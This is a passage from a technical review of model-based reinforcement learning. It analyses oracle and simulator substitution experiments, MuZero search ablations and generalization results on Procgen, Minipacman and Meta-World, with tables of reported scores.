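An oracle can also make a component look more important than it is, by giving the agent information that no learned model could provide. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe route worth 10 points and a corridor that yields 16 points half the time and nothing otherwise. An agent with the wrong odds enters the corridor and averages 8. With the right odds, it would take the safe route and score 10. But if the experimenter gives the search a copy of the running game that includes the state of the random number generator, the search can reveal in advance whether the ghost will catch the agent. The agent then enters the corridor only when it is safe, and averages $0.5 \times 16 + 0.5 \times 10 = 13$. The swap seems to gain 5 points, although a perfect model of the odds would gain only 2.

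This mistake is easy to make with video games. Hausknecht and Stone, in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that "random" events on the Atari commonly came from a generator with a hard-coded starting value, and in other games from the player's own actions. A copy of such a game therefore produces the same "random" events as the original when given the same actions. Where the simulator allows it, experimenters can give each copy a fresh random seed, but they then need more simulations to average out the noise.

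Another remedy is to penalize the planner for using knowledge of the future. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses the fact that a planner with this knowledge gives an upper bound on what any policy without it can achieve. The bound is often loose, and the penalty tightens it. In the corridor, the ideal penalty is the actual payoff minus the expected one, which subtracts 8 points when the agent would get through and adds 8 when it would not. The corridor is then worth 8 in every game, so the planner takes the safe route and the bound falls from 13 to the correct 10. Calculating that penalty requires the true expected payoff, which experimenters rarely have. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) also warns that planning with hindsight gives overly optimistic values.

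Hidden state causes a similar problem, as with the ghost timers in Ms. Pac-Man. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) studies partially observed environments and therefore reports two references. One uses hand-written, manually checked models with the same planner and keeps the state hidden. A learned model could in principle match this reference, and sometimes beats it because the planner is only approximate. The other is an agent that observes the true state and plans exactly, which no agent with partial observations can equal. The performance gap between the learned and hand-written models is the better guide to how much more accurate learning could help.

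A simulator also has exact information about when an episode ends. If it stops at the goal while the learned model always runs for a fixed number of steps, the swap changes the planner's stopping rule as well as the accuracy of its predictions. The oracle in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) avoids this by running every candidate sequence to its last action, even if the agent passes through the goal. It also renders the final state as an image and passes it through the agent's frozen encoder, so the scoring rule gets its usual kind of input. In one environment, setting the simulator's state did not restore the internals of the physics solver, so the oracle has to restart the episode and replay every action so far, which takes longer as the episode goes on.

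### Controls and their costs

The easiest control is to record what the neighbouring components receive before and after the swap, which needs no new training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) did this for experiments that alter a network's internal activity. It measured how far the altered states were from natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the least average distance that the points in one set must move to match another, and compared the result with the distance between two sets of natural states. The three common methods it tested all moved the states further than natural variation did.

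In the step-length example, the reward predictor used to receive 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6.0 on the walk from the usual start. With the true dynamics it receives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a distance of 0.6. The first four changes make no difference, because the predicted reward is zero before and after, and only the move from 6.0 to 5.0 breaks the agent. Grant and colleagues draw the same distinction between harmless shifts, which do not affect the later layers, and pernicious ones, which activate pathways the network does not normally use. A large distance is therefore a reason for further tests, but it does not prove that the swap result is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds cases in which the pernicious interventions are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

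Experimenters can also swap in a partly improved component. If the predicted step shrinks gradually from 1.2 towards 1.0, the agent begins to fail from its usual starting point as soon as the step drops below 1.18. Failure after such a small correction suggests that a neighbouring component has adapted to the error. When experimenters can blend the learned and true predictions, testing each intermediate version requires only another round of test episodes. Blending the weights of two networks is riskier. When Qin and colleagues mixed pairs of reaching controllers, many of the intermediate versions failed almost every time.

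A graded swap can also correct one stage of a component and leave another as it was learned. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) first replaced the whole world model with the simulator. It then passed the simulator's true next observation through the learned encoding and back, to imitate a world model that predicts perfectly but encodes imperfectly. The agent did about equally well in both tests, so the learned model's main fault was in prediction. Substitution-induced shift is less of a concern here because the agent had trained with the real simulator and was given the learned model only afterwards.

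A matched sham swap replaces a component with an equally inaccurate one from elsewhere, usually a second training run. In the corridor, a model with a step of 0.8 is as wrong as one with 1.2, but it predicts 4.0 after five steps and the agent fails. Since accuracy has not changed, the drop in performance must come from the mismatch. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca et al., 2025) reports scores from a driving game for agents that combined an encoder and a controller from separate training runs, with the same task and green background but different seeds. The combined agents averaged 175 points, with a standard deviation of 304. A linear translation between the two internal codes, fitted on matching observations, raised the average to 822.

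Such a translation is a useful control because it leaves the neighbouring parts frozen and takes less compute than retraining them. Multiplying true positions by 1.2 before they reach the original reward predictor would let the corridor agent succeed from both starts. But the translation has to be accurate enough for the task. In a moon-landing game, translation raised the average score for one pairing from −413 to 19, while agents with their original parts scored 221.

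Retraining the neighbouring components on the new component's output is the control that requires the most compute, because each combination of swap and seed needs its own training run. The training data should come only from the original levels. If it includes unfamiliar levels, the neighbouring components also learn from those, and any gain can't be attributed to the swap alone. For a fair comparison, the original agent needs the same amount of extra training.

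*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much retraining can change a conclusion. Researchers often test which pixels an image classifier needs by blanking some out and watching accuracy fall. On intact images, the network in this study was right 76.7% of the time. With a random 90% of the pixels blanked out, the same network, without retraining, was right only 0.5% of the time, but networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.5%. About 63 of the 76 points lost were therefore due to the unfamiliar look of the images and not to missing information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to make sure that the result did not depend on one lucky run.

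Retraining also produces a different network from the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If two inputs carry the same information, a retrained network can switch to the second when the first is removed, even if the original relied entirely on the first. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes a similar choice between explaining why a particular model made its decision, which an applicant wants to know, and finding which features matter in the world, which a scientist wants to know. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) adds that shuffling the inputs of a frozen model forces it to extrapolate, and that the alternatives all need more computation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted tests that reduce the extrapolation.

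An engineer who plans to update one component of a model-based agent and ship the rest unchanged needs the result of the frozen swap, including any harm from the shift. A research team deciding which component to work on learns more from the retrained swap. In the step-length example, the team needs correct dynamics, even though they don't help the engineer.

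## Search and the true simulator in MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues ran both frozen and retrained experiments on MuZero to find out what search contributes. They deliberately chose eight varied tasks. Two were Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, and a third was Minipacman. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In Go, the agent played on a small 9×9 board against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. In the other three tasks, the agent controlled a simulated body to swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) or stand up (Humanoid). The agents used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 elsewhere. Full MuZero was strong on all eight tasks, solving 97% of the Sokoban levels and winning 72% of the Go games.

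### Five versions of the agent

MuZero uses search to produce the policies that the network learns to imitate, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves at test time. The five versions of the agent differ in which of these purposes they use a deep search for. Scores run from 0 for an untrained agent to 100 for full MuZero, and the table gives the median across tasks.

| Version | Policy targets from | Moves in training from | Moves at test time from | Median score |
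|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One-step lookahead | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7 |
| Learn | Deep search | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | One-step lookahead | Deep search | Policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Deep search | Deep search | Policy prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Deep search | Deep search | Deep search | 100 |

Deep search in either training role adds 20 to 22 points to One-Step, and in both roles it adds 43.6. Search at test time adds the last 9.7. From this, Hamrick and colleagues concluded that search helps MuZero mainly during training. The scores for individual tasks are less uniform:

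| Task | Data | Learn | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7 | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 86.2 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 57.7 | 46.0 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 75.7 | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 104.9 | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 109.4 | 91.9 | 100.3 |

Without search at test time, MuZero lost 67 points on Acrobot and 45 on Go, but no more than 13 on any other task. On Hero and Minipacman, it did best when it used search to collect the data and one-step lookahead to compute the targets.

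Acrobot's score of about zero in the Learn column is probably due to a poor model. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations, the Learn agent began to earn rewards. Across the five tasks where they tried it, this extra objective usually sped up learning but otherwise changed little, so the overall pattern does not seem to depend on MuZero's model being value-equivalent.

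### Why the gains do not isolate search

Deep search can be used or left out for each of three jobs, which gives eight possible agents, and Hamrick and colleagues ran five. The only one that used deep search at test time also used it for both jobs in training. The 9.7 points are therefore the loss from removing one job from an agent that used deep search for all three, while the gains of 20 to 22 points come from adding one job to an agent that used it for none, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

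The two training roles also interact in at least one task. In Sokoban, letting search choose the training moves adds 18.7 points when the targets come from deep search. When the targets come from one-step lookahead, it cannot have added anything, because the Data agent scored 0, the lowest possible score. The interaction is therefore at least 18.7 points. Pooling the tasks hides this effect. A statistical test on all the tasks together detected no interaction, and the overall medians give one of only 1.8 points.

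The agents differ in more than their use of search. The One-Step agent's model trained to predict only one step ahead, while the other models trained to predict five, so part of the gain from One-Step to Learn or Data may come from the longer prediction horizon. Letting search choose the training moves also changes which states the agent visits, and the encoder, transition model, value function and policy prior all learn from those states.

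The last comparison is the cleanest, because Learn+Data and full MuZero train the same way and differ only in how they act at test time. But the policy prior learns to imitate the search throughout training, so the 9.7 points measure what search adds to a network that already has much of the benefit of search.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, show how much this can matter. They trained AlphaZero agents for Go and for Gomoku, a game of getting five in a row. During training, testing, both or neither, a rule-based module directed the search towards urgent moves, such as blocking an opponent about to win. The table shows how often the Gomoku agents made a defensive move that the position required:

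| Training | Module off at test time | Module on at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 13.8% | 100% |
| With the module | 26.3% | 100% |

At test time, the module adds 86.2 points to the first network's score and 73.7 to the second's. A study that compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a gain of 86.2 points but could not determine how much of it came from what the network had learned. The interaction arises here because scores reach the maximum, since the module restricts the search to the required moves and so nearly guarantees a perfect score. Li and colleagues switched a tactical aid on and off, not search itself, but the MuZero experiment has the same gap. Test-time search could add far more than 9.7 points for an agent trained without deep search.

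Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning With World Models*, tested something close to the missing combinations on simulated robot arms. Their agent searches through a learned model to choose actions, but its policy and Q-function learn only from real transitions, with ordinary Q-learning targets instead of targets from search. Using search both to collect data and to act at test time gave more consistent improvement than using it for either purpose alone. Test-time search can therefore help an agent that has never learned to imitate search.

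Switching off the tree search may not stop an agent from planning, either. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that a Sokoban agent with no explicit model plans inside its own network. In levels designed to penalize short-sighted pushes, extra "thinking steps" before the first move let the agent extend its internal plan and notice the trap. If MuZero's policy prior has learned to do something similar, switching off the tree search removes only the search outside the network.

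### How much search the training needs

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the search that the agent used in training, but still tested the agent on its policy prior alone. They limited the tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 moves or left it unlimited. In most tasks the depth made little difference, and a depth of two gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in those two games, as well as in Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but made the Minipacman agents worse.

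A second setting controlled how far down the tree the search used its selection formula before switching to sampling moves from the policy prior. This setting had no detectable effect in tasks other than Go, and the evidence for an effect in Go was borderline. For most of these tasks, the search could therefore use the formula only at the root, which makes it much easier to run in parallel.

The number of simulations mattered more. Larger budgets generally produced better policies in every task, but in many tasks performance fell at the highest budgets. Ms. Pac-Man agents learned well with only two simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that agents could learn that game effectively with six simulations, too few to try each of its eight actions once.

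### More search at test time

In the frozen experiments, Hamrick and colleagues varied the search budget of trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on every task except Go. The agents scored 7.4 points higher with their usual search than with the policy prior alone. Searching more than usual did not generally help, and at 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points below the score at the usual budget.

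They then replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator. The simulator supplies both the next state and the reward, so this swap corrects two components at once and leaves the value function and policy prior unchanged. It probably causes less substitution-induced shift than many swaps, because MuZero trains the value function and policy prior on encoded real observations as well as on predicted states.

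With 25, 125 or 625 simulations, the simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 points over the original agent. At an equal budget of 625 simulations, agents with the simulator scored about 2 points above the original agent and those with the learned model scored 4.7 below it, which suggests that the model's errors lowered scores by around 7 points. A more accurate model made a bigger difference when the agent relied on the model more.

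The next table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. A value of 1 would mean that more search always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. Values between −0.35 and 0.35 here are not statistically significant.

| Task | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Cheetah | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 0.32 | 0.48 |
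| Hero | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | −0.23 | 0.97 |
| Minipacman | −0.39 | 0.46 |
| Sokoban | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Correct predictions made extra search helpful in Cheetah, Ms. Pac-Man and Minipacman. The correlations don't measure the size of the gain, which was small in most tasks. In Sokoban, the agents already solved 96% of the levels, so they could hardly improve. In Ms. Pac-Man, where they could improve much more, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations. But some of that gain may come from the hidden ghost timers that the simulator leaks.

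The original MuZero paper includes a similar comparison for full-size Go, the kind of task missing from the simulator test. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the agents up to 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as much as in training. MuZero with its learned model played about as well as AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules, at every search time tested.

However, AlphaZero is a separately trained agent with a larger network, and it also uses the rules to exclude illegal moves throughout the tree and to recognize the end of the game. Comparing it with MuZero is therefore not an oracle substitution. The matching curves show that a complete agent with a learned model can be as strong as one with a perfect simulator. MuZero might still improve with the true rules, because a better value function could be making up for errors in its model.

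Across the 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped much less. Scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. They suggested that the model might be less accurate in Atari than in Go. Swapping in the simulator tests that explanation in two of the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, extra search was very useful with the simulator, which fits the explanation, although the hidden timers may have contributed. In Hero, extra search had no detectable effect even with the simulator, so the explanation does not fit that game.

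### Breadth-first search and the value function

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search procedure with breadth-first search, which looks at every action from the current state before going a level deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest estimated return. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the simulator's perfect predictions replaced those of the learned model.

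The clearest case is Sokoban, which has five actions, so five expansions are enough to try each one once. The simulator predicts all five outcomes correctly, and the agent then takes the action that its value function rates highest. This agent played much worse than one that followed the policy prior without search. Since the transitions and rewards were correct, the value function is the likely cause.

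A competent agent rarely visits the states that follow a bad move, so its value estimates there may be badly wrong without affecting its usual play. Suppose the policy prior gives the correct push a probability of 0.92 and each of the other four actions 0.02. The value estimate after the correct push is accurate, but the estimate after each other action has an independent one-in-five chance of being higher. Breadth-first search then picks a wrong action with a probability of $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, which is a scoring failure because the search did try the correct push.

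MuZero's usual search mostly avoids the problem because, with a small budget, it rarely tries actions with a low prior. The policy prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among states where the value function is reliable.

The experiment does not prove that value errors caused the whole collapse, because no version of it used correct values and the breadth-first search did more than ignore the prior. It also passed the highest value up the tree, where MuZero takes an average, and chose the final action by value instead of by visit count. Both changes make a single overestimate more damaging. Some tasks also have too many actions to try. Cheetah has six controls with five settings each, or 15,625 combinations, so 625 expansions cannot cover even the first move.

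Search with the learned model also seems to need the prior. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), search without the prior failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, even though random rollouts had replaced the value function.

### New mazes

Hamrick and colleagues tested generalization with the Minipacman agents that had trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, both in new mazes from the generator and in the standard maze. With the learned model, search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. With the simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. The results were similar for both kinds of maze. The agents with the simulator still levelled off well below agents that had trained directly on the test distribution. The number of training mazes predicted the score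 more strongly than the search budget did.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute the early decline to errors that build up over long imagined sequences. The simulator makes no such errors, so they blame its later decline on the value function and policy prior. The selection formula supports that explanation. The bonus for an action that the search has not yet tried grows with the budget:

| Simulations | Bonus with a prior of 0.02 |
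|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 |
| 125 | 0.28 |
| 625 | 0.64 |
| 3,125 | 1.56 |

The rescaled returns never exceed 1, so the bonus at 3,125 simulations outweighs even an alternative with the highest possible estimated return. With a large enough budget, the policy prior no longer keeps the search from trying actions that the policy almost never takes, and the search encounters the same unreliable values as breadth-first search.

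### Can planning alone generalize?

Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning alone is not enough for strong generalization. They also pointed out that search cannot make up for a value function and policy that do not generalize, and that if these do generalize, the agent may not need a model.

The evidence for the first half comes from one toy game and at most 100 training mazes, though tests on the more varied Procgen levels come later. The comparison with direct training is also demanding, because in the standard maze the reference agents had practised on the same maze they were tested in. Falling short of them shows only that search does not replace practice, not that it generalizes badly.

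A more basic limit is that every agent kept its old value function and policy prior. The experiment therefore tests only one kind of search, with correct transitions and rewards but unreliable values. Using values suited to the new mazes, or a different search with the old values, might give different results.

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tried a different search. Their agents learned to cross an 8×8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. At test time the gaps moved. The agents searched with the true layout of the new maze but kept the value function and policy prior from the old one. When both gaps had switched sides, standard AlphaZero search failed, even with larger search budgets. Removing the policy prior from the selection formula was not enough to fix this.

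The old value function assigns a high value to the blocked gap because the route used to run through it. Walking into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was, so only discounting reduces the estimate. With a discount of 0.95, ten such moves in a row still leave 60% of the original value. The search can therefore use its whole budget on moves into the wall without exploring the route to the new gap.

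Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways. It follows the highest estimated return with no exploration bonus, keeps the useful part of its tree after each move, and deletes any action that leads back to a state already on the same path. The new agent found near-optimal routes even with small budgets. When the ablation removed loop blocking, performance fell to nearly zero at every budget, and even a tree of 512 nodes did not get past the obstacle.

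The result is a counterexample to the idea that search needs a value function or policy that generalizes. Like breadth-first search, this planner ignores the policy prior and relies on faulty values. But it follows promising paths far enough to find dead ends using the true transitions, whereas a shallow search relies on the value estimate. The mazes are very easy, though, with 64 squares, one reward and nothing else moving. In Minipacman the ghosts move and the food disappears, so exact states repeat less often and blocking repeats would probably help less.

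Other evidence supports Hamrick and colleagues' warning about values. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) studied sampling planners for simulated bodies by comparing TD-MPC2, which is designed to search, with MR.Q, which learns a similar model but normally acts without searching. The two models were about equally accurate, but adding the same search procedure improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of 17 tasks and made MR.Q worse on 16.

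The likely reason is a mismatch during training. MR.Q's value function learns to evaluate the policy's actions, but once search is added, the search chooses the actions that produce the data. The value function then has to evaluate actions unlike those in its data, and it tends to overestimate them. Chang and colleagues found much larger overestimates after adding search, and they addressed this by training ten value functions and always using the lowest estimate.

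On the Gym benchmark tasks, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search and 0.67 with ordinary search, while the revised agent scored 1.54. The revision included a few smaller changes, but going back to two value functions lowered its score by 0.63. On the DeepMind Control Suite, from which Hamrick and colleagues took Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid, the revised agent scored 0.81. This was better than MR.Q with ordinary search, which scored 0.65, but slightly worse than MR.Q without search, which scored 0.84.

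## Agents with and without a model on unseen game levels

MR.Q learns a model but scores well without searching in it, so part of a model's benefit may come from learning it rather than planning with it. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced MR.Q, suggests that the internal representation could be the most valuable part of model-based learning, but it tested the agent only on standard benchmarks. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) had already tried something similar on game levels its agents had never played.

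### New levels and new tasks

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games. A program generates each game's levels, varying features such as the layout, artwork and enemy positions. Chaser resembles Ms. Pac-Man. In Climber, the player collects stars from platforms while avoiding flying monsters, and in Maze, a mouse looks for cheese in mazes of up to 25×25 squares. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model-free agent needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. They recommended training on 500 levels, which is about when agents begin to generalize.

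To average across games, they rescale each raw score $R$:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable raw score. $R_{\min}$ is the raw score of a policy trained without seeing the screen, so an agent that does worse than this blind policy gets a negative normalized score. In Maze, $R_{\min}$ is 4 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. Anand and colleagues' MuZero got a normalized score of −0.25 on new mazes, which is 2.5 raw points. If each piece of cheese is worth 10 points, it found the cheese in about a quarter of the mazes, compared with 40% for the blind policy.

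Anand and colleagues distinguish procedural generalization (new layouts and artwork under the same rules) from task generalization (a new reward function in the same world). Everything the agent learned about walls and enemies still applies in a new level. In a new task, the transition model may still be correct, but the reward predictor and value function were learned for a different goal.

### A Q-learning agent built to match MuZero

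The agents trained on 500 hard levels of each game for 30 million frames. The MuZero agent was a version that keeps repeating its search on old data to improve its training targets. For comparison, Anand and colleagues built a Q-learning agent with the same code, network design and replay method. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from occasional random moves, and never searches. But it is not entirely model-free, because it calculates

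$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $s'$ is the next hidden state, as predicted by a one-step model. A second Q-learning agent trained its model to predict five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but still did not search.

Other versions had an extra self-supervised objective, which uses the observations as the training signal. The *reconstruction* objective trains the model to reproduce future screens. The *contrastive* objective trains it to pick out the encoding of the true future screen from among others. The *self-predictive* objective trains it to predict the encoding that a slowly updated copy of the agent's network will give to a future screen.

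The table gives median scores over three seeds, or five for plain MuZero and MuZero with reconstruction.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Range over seeds, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35–0.37 |
| Q-learning with five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44–0.47 |
| Q-learning with five-step model and reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45–0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.55 |
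| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54–0.75 |
| MuZero with contrastive objective | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61–0.65 |
| MuZero with self-predictive objective | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57–0.64 |

On new levels, MuZero beats plain Q-learning by 0.14. Learning the five-step model accounts for 0.09 of that, or nearly two-thirds, without any planning.

The other 0.05 comes from several changes at once. MuZero has a policy prior, which the Q-learning agents lack, and it uses search both in training and at test time. Hamrick and colleagues tested these uses of search separately, but Anand and colleagues did not. Anand and colleagues also never ran a trained MuZero agent on new levels with search switched off, or with the game's simulator in place of its model. Their scores therefore don't show whether the remaining failures come from the transition model, the value function, the policy prior or the search.

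Four of the agents cover every combination of using or omitting planning and reconstruction. Planning raises the score by 0.05 without reconstruction and by 0.03 with it. This interaction of −0.02 is too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. The agent that reconstructs but never plans scored 0.54 and plain MuZero scored 0.50, though their ranges overlap.

Planning also helped less on new levels. MuZero beat the Q-learning agent with a five-step model by 0.12 on the training levels but by only 0.05 on new ones. The 0.05 is an average over 16 games. In 14 of them, MuZero did at least as well as the Q-learning agent, with an average lead of 0.14. In the other two it scored much lower, with 0.24 against 0.68 in Chaser and 0.31 against 0.72 in FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit while steering through gaps in walls.

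### What the model keeps track of

Anand and colleagues blame such failures on a poor model, whose errors build up as the agent plans. To check, they trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into images, without letting it affect what MuZero learned. In Chaser, plain MuZero's hidden states contained the player's exact position at the current step but not five steps ahead, while those of the agent with reconstruction still contained it. Reconstruction also preserved more detail about the characters in Climber.

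The scores fit this explanation better in Climber than in Chaser. Reconstruction raised the Climber score from 0.42 to 0.76 but left the Chaser score at 0.24, so recovering the player's position was apparently not enough in Chaser. The contrastive and self-predictive objectives both raised the Chaser score to 0.89. The images are also not quite comparable. The decoder for plain MuZero minimized the average pixel error, which gives a small character little weight, while the reconstruction objective also penalized the single worst pixel. A blurred player may therefore result from the decoder as well as the model.

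Searching with the simulator would test the explanation directly. But Cobbe and colleagues note that the enemies' pseudorandom decisions in Chaser depend on the level's seed. A copy of the game would therefore reveal those decisions in advance, as with the Atari games.

### More levels

Anand and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. These are the scores on new levels:

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | With contrastive objective | With self-predictive objective |
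|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Plain MuZero scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on its training levels in every row, so its improvement from 0.07 to 0.68 is entirely in generalization. No change to the agent had as large an effect. Self-supervision helped little with 10 levels, but MuZero trained on 100 levels with reconstruction did almost as well as plain MuZero trained on 500. The figures for 10 and 100 levels come from one seed each, and those for unlimited levels from one or two.

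With unlimited levels, the agent trains on the same distribution it is tested on. Reconstruction still raised the score by 0.25 there, so it must help the agent learn the games as well as generalize to new levels. The same is probably true at 500 levels, where the self-predictive objective raised the training score by 0.07 and the test score by 0.14.

### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues tested task generalization on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing an object or picking it up. In the ML-10 and ML-45 tests, an agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempts new ones. "Zero-shot" success is success without training on the new tasks. For fine-tuning, the agents trained on the new tasks for 10 million more frames.

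| Test | Stage | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| ML-10 | New tasks, zero-shot | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| ML-10 | New tasks, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| ML-45 | Training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, zero-shot | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| ML-45 | New tasks, fine-tuned | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

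MuZero initially did better than Q-learning on new tasks, but its lead on ML-45 disappeared with fine-tuning. These tests did not include a Q-learning agent with a five-step model, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from planning. The contrastive objective, one of the two best in Procgen, lowered zero-shot success on ML-10 from 26.5% to 17.0%.

A better transition model has limited value here because the agent still has to find out what earns a reward. Anand and colleagues suggest that exploration may be the main obstacle. They also suspect that a value-equivalent model is biased towards the features that mattered in the training tasks. In an easier test, ML-1, only the goal's position changed. Both agents succeeded at least 97.5% of the time, so planning could improve the results very little.

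### Why the maze results seem to disagree

Jessica Hamrick is an author of both studies, but the Procgen study concludes that planning improves generalization, while the Minipacman study concludes that planning alone is not enough. The studies tested different things. The Minipacman test changed only how trained agents searched, while the Procgen test compared agents that had trained differently from the start. Anand and colleagues, who ran the Procgen study, also use "planning" broadly, to include training on simulated data and model-based training objectives as well as searching for actions.

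The results are compatible because MuZero's last 0.05 in Procgen could come entirely from search during training, where Hamrick and colleagues found most of the benefit.

Some of the disagreement may still be real, since Procgen is a much broader test than Minipacman. Results also depend on how much the new level differs from the old ones. When Tamassia and Böhmer moved only one of the two gaps in their maze, standard search did better without the policy prior in some tests, but still far worse than their modified search.

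### Later comparisons of whole agents

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained policies for seven Procgen games entirely inside a learned model. The model generates future screens by gradually removing noise from random images, and it stays frozen while the policy learns. Training favours starting points from which the policy still has much to learn. The agents did better on unseen levels than agents trained with earlier methods. They don't use the model after training, so the improvement can't come from planning ahead in the new level.

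Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, found a clearer advantage for planning at test time. They compared a sampling planner with five model-free agents in mazes, training each on data from random movements in 5 to 40 layouts. All six agents could reach every goal when the layout stayed fixed, but when trained on five layouts, only the planner generalized to new ones.

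This planner scores a sequence by how close its predicted states come to the goal in the model's internal code. It has no policy prior or value function to carry over from the old layouts, which may explain why it handles new ones better than MuZero did in Minipacman. But no agent in the comparison learned the same model without planning, so the representation could also be responsible. In a separate task with one fixed layout and plenty of good data, the planner had the lowest success rate, 79.6%, while the others reached 86% to 100%.

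### Replacing imagined screens with real ones

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) includes a true component swap on unseen levels. Its agent, Agima, is a single network that proposes an action, generates an image of the result and uses that image to propose the next action. In the main test, it plans and executes five actions before seeing the real environment again.

The test levels were harder than the training levels. Agima trained on Sokoban with two boxes and was tested with four. In a game based on Pac-Man, the grid grew from 9×9 to 12×12, with more food and a ghost that started closer. The maze test used larger mazes. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the block started farther from the centre.

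The experimenters kept the trained network and replaced only the images it received after each proposed action. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Images after each proposed action | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| True images | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |
| Blank grey images | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Last real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
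| None (agent trained without images) | 2% | 1% | 23% | 1% |
| Real feedback after every executed action | 47% | 84% | 62% | 42% |

True images raised success by 29 to 44 points in three of the games but by only 3 in Sokoban, which would be well within the noise for 100 episodes. Agima still failed on 57% of the Sokoban levels with true images, so most of its failures there come from its choice of moves, not its predictions. In Pacman, prediction errors were the larger problem.

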